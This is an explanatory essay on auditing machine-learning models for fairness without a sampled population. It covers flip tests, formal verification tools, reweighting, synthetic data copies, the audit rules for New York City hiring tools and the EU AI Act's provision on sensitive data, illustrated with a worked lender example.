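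The 21 percent is a share of applicants only if every amount is equally common. If 2 percent or 60 percent of real requests fell in that range, then that percentage of applicants would face a decision that could depend on age. Urban and colleagues point out that Libra can use a different distribution if someone supplies one, but the default is uniform, and they used it in all their experiments.

One of these experiments trained eight networks on each of two versions of a German credit dataset. In the first version, every other age group's records were replaced with copies of the largest group's records, including the labels, so age could not matter. The second version was the same, except that some people aged 60 or over who had asked for more than 1,000 euros were given bad credit ratings.

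For loans above 1,000 euros, the median network trained on the biased data discriminated by age on 23.4 percent of the input space, compared with 6.7 percent for the median network trained on the fair data. The tool therefore detected the bias that the researchers had planted. The fair data contained no connection between age and credit, and Urban and colleagues attribute the 6.7 percent to the training process.

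For loans of up to 1,000 euros, the median network trained on the fair data discriminated on 4.75 percent of inputs. Such loans fill just 4 percent of the input space, because the range of possible amounts extends far above 1,000. As a share of the whole space, the discrimination therefore looks negligible, at 0.19 percent. A bank that made only small loans would need the 4.75 percent figure.

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) introduced a faster tool of the same kind. It starts with the whole input space as one region and calculates the range of scores the network can produce there for each value of the protected attribute, such as male and female. If every score in both ranges leads to the same decision, the region is fair. If one range always leads to approval and the other always to rejection, the region is unfair. Otherwise, the tool splits the region in two and checks each half.

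In the FairQuant paper's example, a network makes hiring decisions from gender, an interview score from 1 to 5, and years of experience from 0 to 5. This gives 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. FairQuant first proves that the network makes the same decision for both applicants in every pair with a score of 4 or 5. This certifies 12 pairs, or 40 percent of the input space. FairQuant then splits the remaining region and certifies the 6 pairs with a score of 3, another 20 percent.

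Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant on 32 networks trained on four standard datasets. For the seven networks that predict reoffending, it certified between 97 and 98 percent of the input space as fair and proved the rest unfair. For the 12 networks trained on census data, the certified share ranged from 19 to 91 percent. The rest of the space for those networks remained undecided because the tool stopped before it could prove those regions entirely fair or entirely unfair.

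### What such a percentage means for people

A result of exactly 100 percent fair holds for every population, because no possible applicant would get a different decision if only the protected attribute changed. This is an advantage over testing on records, which may lack some kinds of people. However, the manager's rule would also get 100 percent, since it never uses group.

A figure below 100 percent, whether from a proof or from sampling, doesn't show how many people are affected. The German credit data describe 1,000 real applicants but allow more than 435 trillion possible ones. For one network trained on these data, FairQuant certified 99.8 percent of the possible applicants and left 0.19 percent undecided. That 0.19 percent is over 800 billion possible applicants, and it could include all of a bank's customers or none of them.

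A model can also get a high percentage by giving nearly everyone the same answer. A network that rejected everyone would score 100 percent. The two German credit networks with the highest certified shares, 99.8 and 99.7 percent, were also the two least accurate, at 69 and 71 percent. About 70 percent of the people in that dataset have good credit, so a network that predicted good credit for everyone would be about as accurate.

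### Do the scores agree with measures on real people?

A score from generated inputs could still be a useful warning if models that discriminate on many generated inputs also tend to treat real groups differently. *FairLay-ML* (Yu, 2023) compared results on generated inputs and real records in 24 cases, covering four types of model and six combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Each case included the least fair, most accurate and fairest versions of the model. Yu ranked fairness on real records by the average odds difference, which averages the differences between two groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. For comparison, Themis measured the gap in favourable decisions on uniform inputs.

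Yu found that the two measures agreed about the least fair and fairest versions in 20 of the 24 cases. Their averages also moved together. The average odds difference was 9.5 points for the least fair version, 3.1 for the most accurate, and 1.2 for the fairest, and the Themis gap was 5.5, 2.5, and 1.0, respectively.

The agreement is weaker than this suggests. In two of the 20 cases, the least fair and fairest versions had identical scores on every measure. In nine others, the fairest version scored exactly zero on every measure, probably because it gave everyone the same answer. Almost any audit would rank such a model correctly.

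One of the models, which predicted income from census data, also shows how the zero-gap problem arises in practice. Its average odds difference between men and women was 12 points, yet Themis found a gap of 0.6 points and no discriminatory inputs. Yu found that the model relied heavily on whether a person's relationship status was "husband". Nearly all husbands in the census are men, but when a program draws gender and relationship status separately, half of all husbands are women. Relationship status then no longer indicates gender, and the gap nearly disappears.

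Yu then merged "husband" and "wife" into one value and retrained the model. The average odds difference fell from 12 to 6 points with no loss of accuracy, but the share of inputs that failed the Themis flip test rose from 0 to 1.4 percent. Someone relying on that test alone would have concluded that the change made the model less fair.

Themis found no discriminatory inputs in 50 of the 72 models, while flip tests on the training data found none in 35. Yu concluded that uniform draws are a poor way to look for discriminatory inputs. Themis's stopping rule may also have contributed to the zero scores. The thesis says that each test used 50,000 inputs, but one score is 0.009709, which no whole number of discriminatory inputs out of 50,000 can give. One out of 103 does give it, so Themis probably stopped that test early. Many of the zero scores may therefore come from tests of only about a hundred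 inputs.

*Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compares fairness measures that need a population with measures that don't. The volumetric measure is the size of the part of the input space where the decision depends on the protected attribute. Another version weights each input by how common it is among real people. A third measure, net preference, applies one group's acceptance criteria to the features of both groups and compares the resulting approval rates.

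The same model was fairest by both the volumetric and weighted measures in 11 of 16 trials. Each trial compared four training methods, so the measures would have agreed by chance in about four. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues concluded that the volumetric measure is a suitable substitute when nobody knows the distribution, although the two measures disagreed in the other five trials. Both also measure only direct use of the protected attribute, so both are zero for the manager's rule, even though its net preference is 39 points. Calculating the net preference requires the real incomes and postcodes of each group.

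### When the audit uses the wrong people

To avoid artificial applicants, the regulator might use data on real people from another source. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) studies how wrong an audit can be when its distribution differs from the true one. It measures the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

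They prove by example that the error in a fairness measure can equal this distance. In the example, each applicant belongs to one of two equally large groups, and has a random number between 0 and 1 and a switch that is on or off. When the switch is off, the model approves anyone whose number is above one half. When it is on, the model approves everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

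In the real population, the switch is always off, so both groups have an approval rate of 50 percent and the gap is zero. If the auditor's inputs have the switch on 30 percent of the time, the total variation distance is 0.3. The approval rates become 65 percent for the first group and 35 percent for the second, so the audit finds a 30-point gap that doesn't exist in the real population. This is the opposite of the error for the manager's rule, where the audit gave false reassurance.

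Under the theorem, the error can be as large as the distance, but it can also be larger. In the lender's town, which has two equally large groups, the distance between the real applicants and the uniform draws is 0.27, while the error in the gap is 0.39. When both distributions have equally large groups, the error can be up to twice the distance.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also tested the problem on US census data. They trained a model on people in California to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Among Californians, the true demographic parity gap between men and women was 0.01. When they measured the gap using people from another state, the average error was about 0.13. An audit using people from Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho or Utah would have led to the wrong conclusion about the model.

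These were real people, whose jobs, education and working hours were realistically related to sex, yet the audit's error was more than ten times the true gap. Audit inputs therefore have to be realistic and also resemble the people on whom the model will be used.

In another experiment, the auditor knew only the possible values of each feature and, like the regulator, drew every feature uniformly. On two census datasets, the estimated demographic parity gap converged slowly to a wrong value. To estimate the equalised odds gap, this auditor also drew the correct answers at random. Because these answers are unrelated to the applicants, each group's true positive rate and false positive rate both become its overall approval rate, and the estimated equalised odds gap equals the demographic parity gap.

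### Can anyone change only sex or race?

A flip test assumes that it makes sense to change a person's sex or race and keep everything else the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject this assumption. They criticize causal diagrams in which sex is a separate item with arrows to its effects, such as a student's career objectives and choice of department. Such diagrams imply that sex would still exist, with the same causal power, if those social patterns disappeared.

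Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with religious status. A person's religion consists of beliefs, practices and doctrines, so it can't be a separate cause of them. They argue that sex and race, as social categories, are also made up partly of the patterns shown as effects in the causal diagrams. If so, "the same person, but of another sex" has no clear meaning.

If landlords keep people from group B out of favoured postcodes, as in the earlier example, that treatment may be part of what it means to belong to group B in that town. A flip test changes the entry for group but leaves the postcode alone, so it holds fixed the feature through which the manager's rule disadvantages group B. The uniform audit goes further and removes every connection between group and the rest of a person's life before it compares the groups.

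One reply is that a flip test changes a record and requires no claim about a person. Galhotra and colleagues framed their method as an experiment on software: run a program twice with one field changed and compare the outputs. Anyone can do that without first settling what sex or race is. If a lender's model accepts an application but rejects it when only the entry for race is changed, the model is using that entry, and this matters on any theory of race.

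The reply works for this limited claim, but it does not justify saying that an applicant would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that changing one feature alone can produce unrealistic inputs, because features such as age and education are correlated. In the census data, changing a married man's gender produces a record of a woman who is still listed as a husband, and a model's output for that record is little evidence of how it treats real women.

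The counterfactual approach behind FairPFN avoids many of these impossible records because it also changes whatever the attribute affects. But it requires a causal diagram that separates the attribute from its effects, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say no such diagram can be drawn for sex or race.

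## How should an audit be designed when no population was sampled?

The regulator still has no records from the lender, but it can follow six steps to design an audit that would catch the manager's rule.

| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the target population and the use | An audit of the wrong people or the wrong decision | Anything about the model itself |
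| 2. Examine the labelling rule and task definition | A prejudiced formula or a badly chosen outcome | Errors that the model adds |
| 3. Run flip tests over the whole input space | Direct use of the protected attribute | Proxies such as postcode |
| 4. Build explicit populations and compute group rates | Proxies, and errors that fall on one group | Patterns that the built population lacks |
| 5. Report the range and the worst plausible case | False precision about the population | Cases that nobody thought plausible |
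| 6. Repeat on real users after release | Mistakes in the built populations, and later changes | People who never apply |

### Before any test

The regulator starts by writing down who will apply, what the lender will decide from the model's output, and the approval threshold. The same model can have different gaps in different towns, so a reported gap means little unless the population is named. The threshold matters too, because a second lender using the same model with a stricter threshold would approve different people, and the first lender's audit would not cover the second lender's decisions.

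The regulator next examines the labelling rule and the task definition, asking where the labels came from, which outcome they record, and how the lender weighed a default against the refusal of a good payer. If another model supplied the labels, that model needs an audit too. In this case, the regulator can find the postcode condition just by reading the manager's formula.

A regulator has to examine the labels before running the tests because some fairness measures depend on them. A model that has learned the manager's rule perfectly approves everyone the manager labelled "approve" and nobody else, in both groups. Its equalised odds gap is zero when measured against those labels, but 50 points when measured against who would repay. A regulator that accepted the labels without examining them would find no gap and might never calculate the 50-point one.

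### Flip tests on every possible applicant

Flip tests need no population, so uniform sampling suits them. When the form is too long to try every input, the regulator should fix the number of draws in advance rather than stop after one batch without flips, as Themis can. If n draws contain no flips, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that flips occur in less than about 3/n of the input space. Suppose the model uses group only for seasonal workers, who account for 1/1024 of the possible forms. The regulator would need about 3,100 uniform draws for a 95 percent chance of including at least one seasonal worker. If it already suspects a problem with seasonal workers, it can fix their ten shared answers, draw the other ten at random, and find the problem almost at once.

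The regulator can also change features other than group. Under the manager's rule, changing only the postcode changes the decision for every high earner, and high earners make up half of all uniform draws. This doesn't prove discrimination, because a lender may have good reasons to use a feature. But the regulator now knows that its population must accurately reflect how postcode relates to group.

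### What uniform queries are worth

The regulator may already have thousands of decisions on uniform applicants, and it can reuse them if it knows what the real population looks like. It gives each artificial applicant a weight, according to how common that type is in a group compared with the uniform draw. Write T(x | g) for the share of group g in the target population with features x, U(x) for the share of uniform draws with those features, and f(x) for the decision, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Then

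w(x) = T(x | g) / U(x)

approval rate for group g = Σᵢ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) / Σᵢ w(xᵢ)

High earners from favoured postcodes make up 25 percent of uniform draws, 48 percent of group A and 9 percent of group B, so their weight is 0.48 / 0.25 = 1.92 for group A and 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36 for group B. Since the manager's rule approves only these people, the weighted approval rates are 0.25 × 1.92 = 48 percent and 0.25 × 0.36 = 9 percent. Weighting the same decisions this way gives the true gap of 39 points, where the uniform audit found none.

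Reweighting has a cost, because a few heavily weighted applicants can dominate the estimate. The usual way to express this is the effective sample size, roughly the number of direct draws from the population that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The loss of precision from weighting is small with four types of applicant, where 1,000 uniform queries are about as informative as 707 drawn from group A or 743 drawn from group B. On a long form, the loss is severe. If the target population is spread evenly over 1/1024 of the input space, a query has a weight of 1,024 if it falls in that part and zero otherwise, so a million uniform queries are about as informative as 977 drawn from the population.

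Real answers are seldom spread evenly, which can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the earlier form has 20 questions and 90 percent of people give the usual answer to each. A usual answer has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and an unusual one 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so each question divides the effective sample size by (1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64. Twenty questions divide it by 1.64²⁰, or about 19,800. A million queries then give an effective sample size of about 50, and the margin of error on an approval rate near one half is about 14 points.

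An auditor who can choose the inputs should therefore draw them directly from the population. Reweighting requires the same knowledge of the population, so it makes sense mainly when the auditor can't query the model again or wants to use one set of decisions for several similar populations.

### Building a population without the lender's records

Census tables are an obvious place to start, because they cover nearly everyone and include group membership. But they describe residents, who may differ from the people who apply for loans. They also lack many of the features a lender uses, such as credit history. The tables must also come from the right place, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues showed in tests with people from other states.

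If no single source has every feature, the regulator can try to link several. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, describe a bank whose records contain savings and occupation but not race, and a census that contains occupation and race. Their simplest method draws an occupation, then uses it to draw savings from the bank's records and race from the census figures. This assumes that savings and race are unrelated among people with the same occupation.

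They tested three such methods on census, criminal justice and credit data by splitting each dataset into two parts that shared one column. The resulting populations gave fairness measures close to the real ones. In the best cases on census data, the average odds difference was off by 0.003 for race and 0.010 for sex. Errors were larger for age in the credit data.

The test was easier than the regulator's task would be. Both parts came from the same people and used the same definitions and dates, but a bank's records and a census are unlikely to match this way. The shared column could also be very informative. In one split of the census data, it was relationship status, and nearly everyone recorded as a husband is a man.

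In the lender's town, linking would hide about half of the gap in approval rates between the groups. Suppose one public survey has income and postcode, and another has income and group. Across the town, 63 percent of high earners live in favoured postcodes. Linking the surveys on income assigns that figure to both groups, although the true figures are 80 percent for group A and 30 percent for group B. The manager's rule then appears to approve 38 percent of group A and 19 percent of group B. The assumption fails because group B is less likely than group A to live in a favoured postcode even at the same income, which is the pattern the audit has to detect.

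### Do synthetic copies hide the gap?

A third option is to use synthetic records from a generator fitted to the private records, so the auditor doesn't have to keep anyone's file. Two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether this works.

Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, propose that an auditor make a synthetic copy of the records as soon as they arrive and then delete the originals. They made 100 copies of each of three datasets and compared six fairness measures on the real and synthetic data, for five models in all. The average difference was below 0.1 for every model, and they concluded that the copies were a good approximation.

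That standard is too lax, because most of the real gaps were small. An auditor who had no data and reported zero on all six measures would have had an average error below 0.1 for four of the five models. The large gaps are more informative. One model for predicting income had a demographic parity gap between men and women of 19 points on the real data and 1 point on the copies. For another, the gap fell from 17 points to less than 1. On criminal justice data the copies came closer to the real gap, with 8 points compared with 13 on the real data.

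The generator probably caused much of this loss. It preserves how common each value is, but it keeps only the strongest links between pairs of features, arranged as a tree. With 14 features, that is 13 of the 91 possible pairs. If sex and income are connected only through a chain of other features, their connection can weaken at every step. The generator also adds random noise to protect privacy. Yuan and Wang report that adding a direct link between the protected attribute and the outcome made the copies more accurate, but an auditor has to know in advance which link to add.

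Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (*Access Denied*, 2025) tested four synthetic data generators on records of about 26,000 people on parole in Georgia and 222,000 people on low incomes in New York State. They also created versions of both datasets with a much larger gap between groups, by reassigning most people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group. For each synthetic copy, they checked whether the estimated gap fell within the 95 percent confidence interval from an audit on the real records.

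The estimates almost never fell inside the interval. For the three generators with exact figures, at most 8 percent did when the real gap was small, and fewer than 1 percent when it was large. Whenever there was a real gap, the copies understated it. For one generator, PrivBayes, the estimates indicated equal treatment regardless of the real gap.

This test is strict because an audit on many records has a narrow interval, so an estimate can be close and still fall outside it. But random samples of 30 percent of the real records passed about two-thirds of the time, so strictness alone can't explain why the copies passed less than 8 percent of the time. The direction of the errors matters more, because an auditor who relied on these copies would tend to clear unfair models.

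The two studies therefore disagree more about what counts as close than about the data. The first study averaged six measures, several of them near zero, which hid the loss of the large gaps. The second study examined one gap at a time and deliberately included large ones. I think the second design suits an audit much better, because an audit is meant to find large gaps. Before deleting the originals, an auditor who follows Yuan and Wang's plan could at least compare them with the copy on a few models.

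Zaccour and colleagues also found a better way to protect privacy. The firm counts the correct and incorrect decisions for each group, adds a little random noise and releases only the noisy counts. With all the audit records and a moderate amount of noise, every estimate fell inside the real interval. Counts alone can be enough to act on. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used them to compare groups in a fraud-detection system for childcare benefits, and its analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination. However, counts don't show why a gap exists, and they aren't available until someone has run the model on real people.

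### Reporting a range

Each way of building a population can produce a different gap for the same model. These are the results for the manager's rule:

| How the regulator builds the population | Gap it finds |
|---|---|
| Draws every feature uniformly | 0 points |
| Links public surveys on income | 19 points |
| Links public surveys on postcode | 26 points |
| Uses each group's own rates, with income and postcode independent within the group | 39 points |
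| Considers every population that fits each group's own rates | 10 to 60 points |

The last row assumes the regulator knows only that 60 percent of group A have high incomes and 80 percent live in favoured postcodes, and that both figures are 30 percent for group B. At least 40 percent of group A must then have both, because 60 and 80 add up to 40 more than 100, and at most 60 percent can. In group B, the share with both could be anything from 0 to 30 percent. The gap between the groups is therefore at least 40 − 30 = 10 points and at most 60 − 0 = 60 points.

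This range is wide but doesn't include zero, so the regulator can be confident that the rule favours group A in any town that fits the tables, even without knowing how income and postcode are related. Ramineni and colleagues suggest calculating such bounds as future work.

Some of the extreme cases are implausible. The 60-point gap, for example, requires that no high earner in group B live in a favoured postcode. If a housing survey shows that high earners in each group are at least as likely as low earners to live in a favoured postcode, the range narrows to between 18 and 51 points. The worst plausible case is then a 51-point gap, and the regulator should publish the assumption next to that figure so that the lender can dispute the assumption.

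The same approach works when real records lack information about group membership. New York City requires yearly audits of automated hiring tools, and *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, examined 116 of these audits. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

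In 83 percent of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. If x applicants have no recorded group, the selection rate for group a must lie between

selected / (applied + x) and (selected + x) / (applied + x)

where "selected" and "applied" count only the people known to belong to group a. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.8, and the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. If all 20 are women, the selection rate for women is between 33 and 50 percent, and the ratio between 0.67 and 1.

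In the audits that reported the number of missing records, 70 percent of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. Gerchick and colleagues point out that the missing people are unlikely to belong to a single group. If they were split among groups in the same way as everyone else, the figure would be 28 percent. An auditor who publishes both figures lets readers see how much the result depends on the assumption about which groups the missing people belong to.

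### How much access does an auditor need?

Auditors and companies often argue about how much of a model an outsider should be able to inspect. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compared the benefit of such access with that of more queries or more computing power. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, then trained a second network, the probe, to estimate each classifier's demographic parity gap from 4 to 100 queries. The probe saw the classifier's predictions, either alone or with some of its internal activations.

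More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the probe was fairly large. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access by only 1 to 3. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can see without looking inside the model. An auditor could instead average the outputs for each group directly, which takes almost no computing power, so the result for probe size may not apply to ordinary audits.

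Access mattered much more in a second experiment, where the developer cheated by returning some answers that belonged to a different input. With only yes-or-no answers, the probe did no better than chance at separating honest replies from false ones, however many it was given. Access to the score behind each answer and to the internal activations helped. A regulator should therefore ask for more queries if it trusts the lender's answers, and for access to the model's internals if it doesn't.

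The fairness experiment leaves out the regulator's main difficulty, which is choosing the right population. Goyal and colleagues drew the queries from the same distribution that defined the true gap, so the auditor always had that population.

### Realistic prompts for language models

A language model that screens job applications receives a prompt that might include a CV, a job description and the employer's instructions. Drawing uniformly from all possible texts would produce gibberish, so auditors have to write or collect test prompts. The simplest flip test puts different names into a short template and compares the model's answers.

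Choosing such a template also means choosing a population, perhaps one that no employer uses. The surrounding text can greatly change a model's behaviour. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments on subliminal learning, a model's preference for wolves largely disappeared without its usual system prompt, and a preference for some applicants could depend on context too. An auditor should collect the instructions and job descriptions that employers actually use, pair them with realistic CVs, and repeat the flip test in each setting. The range of results across settings matters as much as the average.

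### After release

Once the lender uses the model, the regulator can replace its built populations with real applicants. To measure the gap to within 3 points, the regulator needs at most about 2,100 people from each group. Small samples can show the gap in the wrong direction. When Zaccour and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 people from records with a true gap of 7 points, the model appeared to disadvantage the other group in more than a tenth of the samples.

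The lender's records will still not show whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the lender can't calculate the full equalised odds gap from them. One remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants the model would refuse and see whether they repay. The lender will lose money on some of these loans, but it will also find good customers it would otherwise have missed.

Testing on real applicants can also make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose people from unfavoured postcodes hear that the lender always refuses them, and stop applying. Everyone who still applies has a favoured postcode, so the manager's rule now approves 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. The gap has fallen from 39 points to 30 although the model has not changed, and 70 percent of group B no longer appears in the records. The regulator should therefore keep testing the model on its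 original population after release.

### New York City's rule on test data

In the Rules of the City of New York, *§ 5-302 Data Requirements* requires an audit of a hiring tool to use historical data from the tool's real use. An employer may rely on "test data", which can include made-up applicants, only if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. The published summary must then explain why test data was used and describe how the auditor generated or obtained it.

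This order is sensible, but there are few requirements. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, that it has set no requirements for test data, to allow flexibility while the field develops. It also hasn't defined statistical significance. It forbids auditors to infer the race or sex of real applicants, but its guidance doesn't require invented applicants to resemble real ones. Employers don't have to act on the results of an audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

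Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports containing the 116 audits. About 16 percent of the reports used test data, 75 percent used historical data, and the rest were unclear about which they used. Some of the test data consisted of applicants' scores drawn uniformly at random with Python's random.uniform function.

If an auditor draws scores uniformly without regard to group, the audit can't detect bias. About half of every group will score above the median, so every impact ratio will be close to 1 whatever the tool does. The regulator's uniform audit of the lender at least ran the model on its random applicants, but here the random numbers replaced the tool's output. Other test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

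Historical data had problems too. Several employers may pool their records for one audit, and an employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit based entirely on other employers' data. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the report. Since employers set different thresholds, a pooled result may not describe the decisions of any one of them.

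DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review in which the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, three quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

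### The European rule on sensitive data

European law limits when anyone may use real data. Data about ethnic origin, religion or health belong to special categories that organisations may process only under strict conditions, and an audit for racial bias may need such data. The EU's AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use these data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds Article 4a, which extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. Its preamble limits the permission to exceptional cases where the processing is strictly necessary.

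AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, states in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that Article 4a applies only if anonymised or synthetic data could not achieve the same purpose. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. The main obligations for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for systems in products that other EU safety laws cover. According to the preamble, the permission in Article 4a should apply before those obligations do, so that providers can look for bias while they prepare.

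The dispute over synthetic copies could therefore affect what auditors may lawfully do. A company that wanted to withhold its records could cite Yuan and Wang's conclusion that copies are good enough. An auditor could reply with Zaccour and colleagues' results, or with the 19-point gap that nearly vanished in Yuan and Wang's own copies. The stronger evidence favours the auditor, at least for the generators in these studies. A better generator might preserve the gaps, but showing that it does would require comparing its copies with real records.
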